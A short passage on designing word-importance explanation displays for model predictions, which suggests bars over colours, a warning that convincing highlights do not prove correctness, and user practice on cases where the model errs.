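Where readers need to compare word scores, bars are safer than colours, and common phrases should count as one feature. The display should also state that a convincing highlight doesn't make the answer correct. But this may not be enough, because a warning made no difference to the median rating in the dog-classifier study by Adebayo and colleagues. Users could also practise, with feedback, on cases where the model is wrong, and a trial could measure whether they then catch more of its errors.
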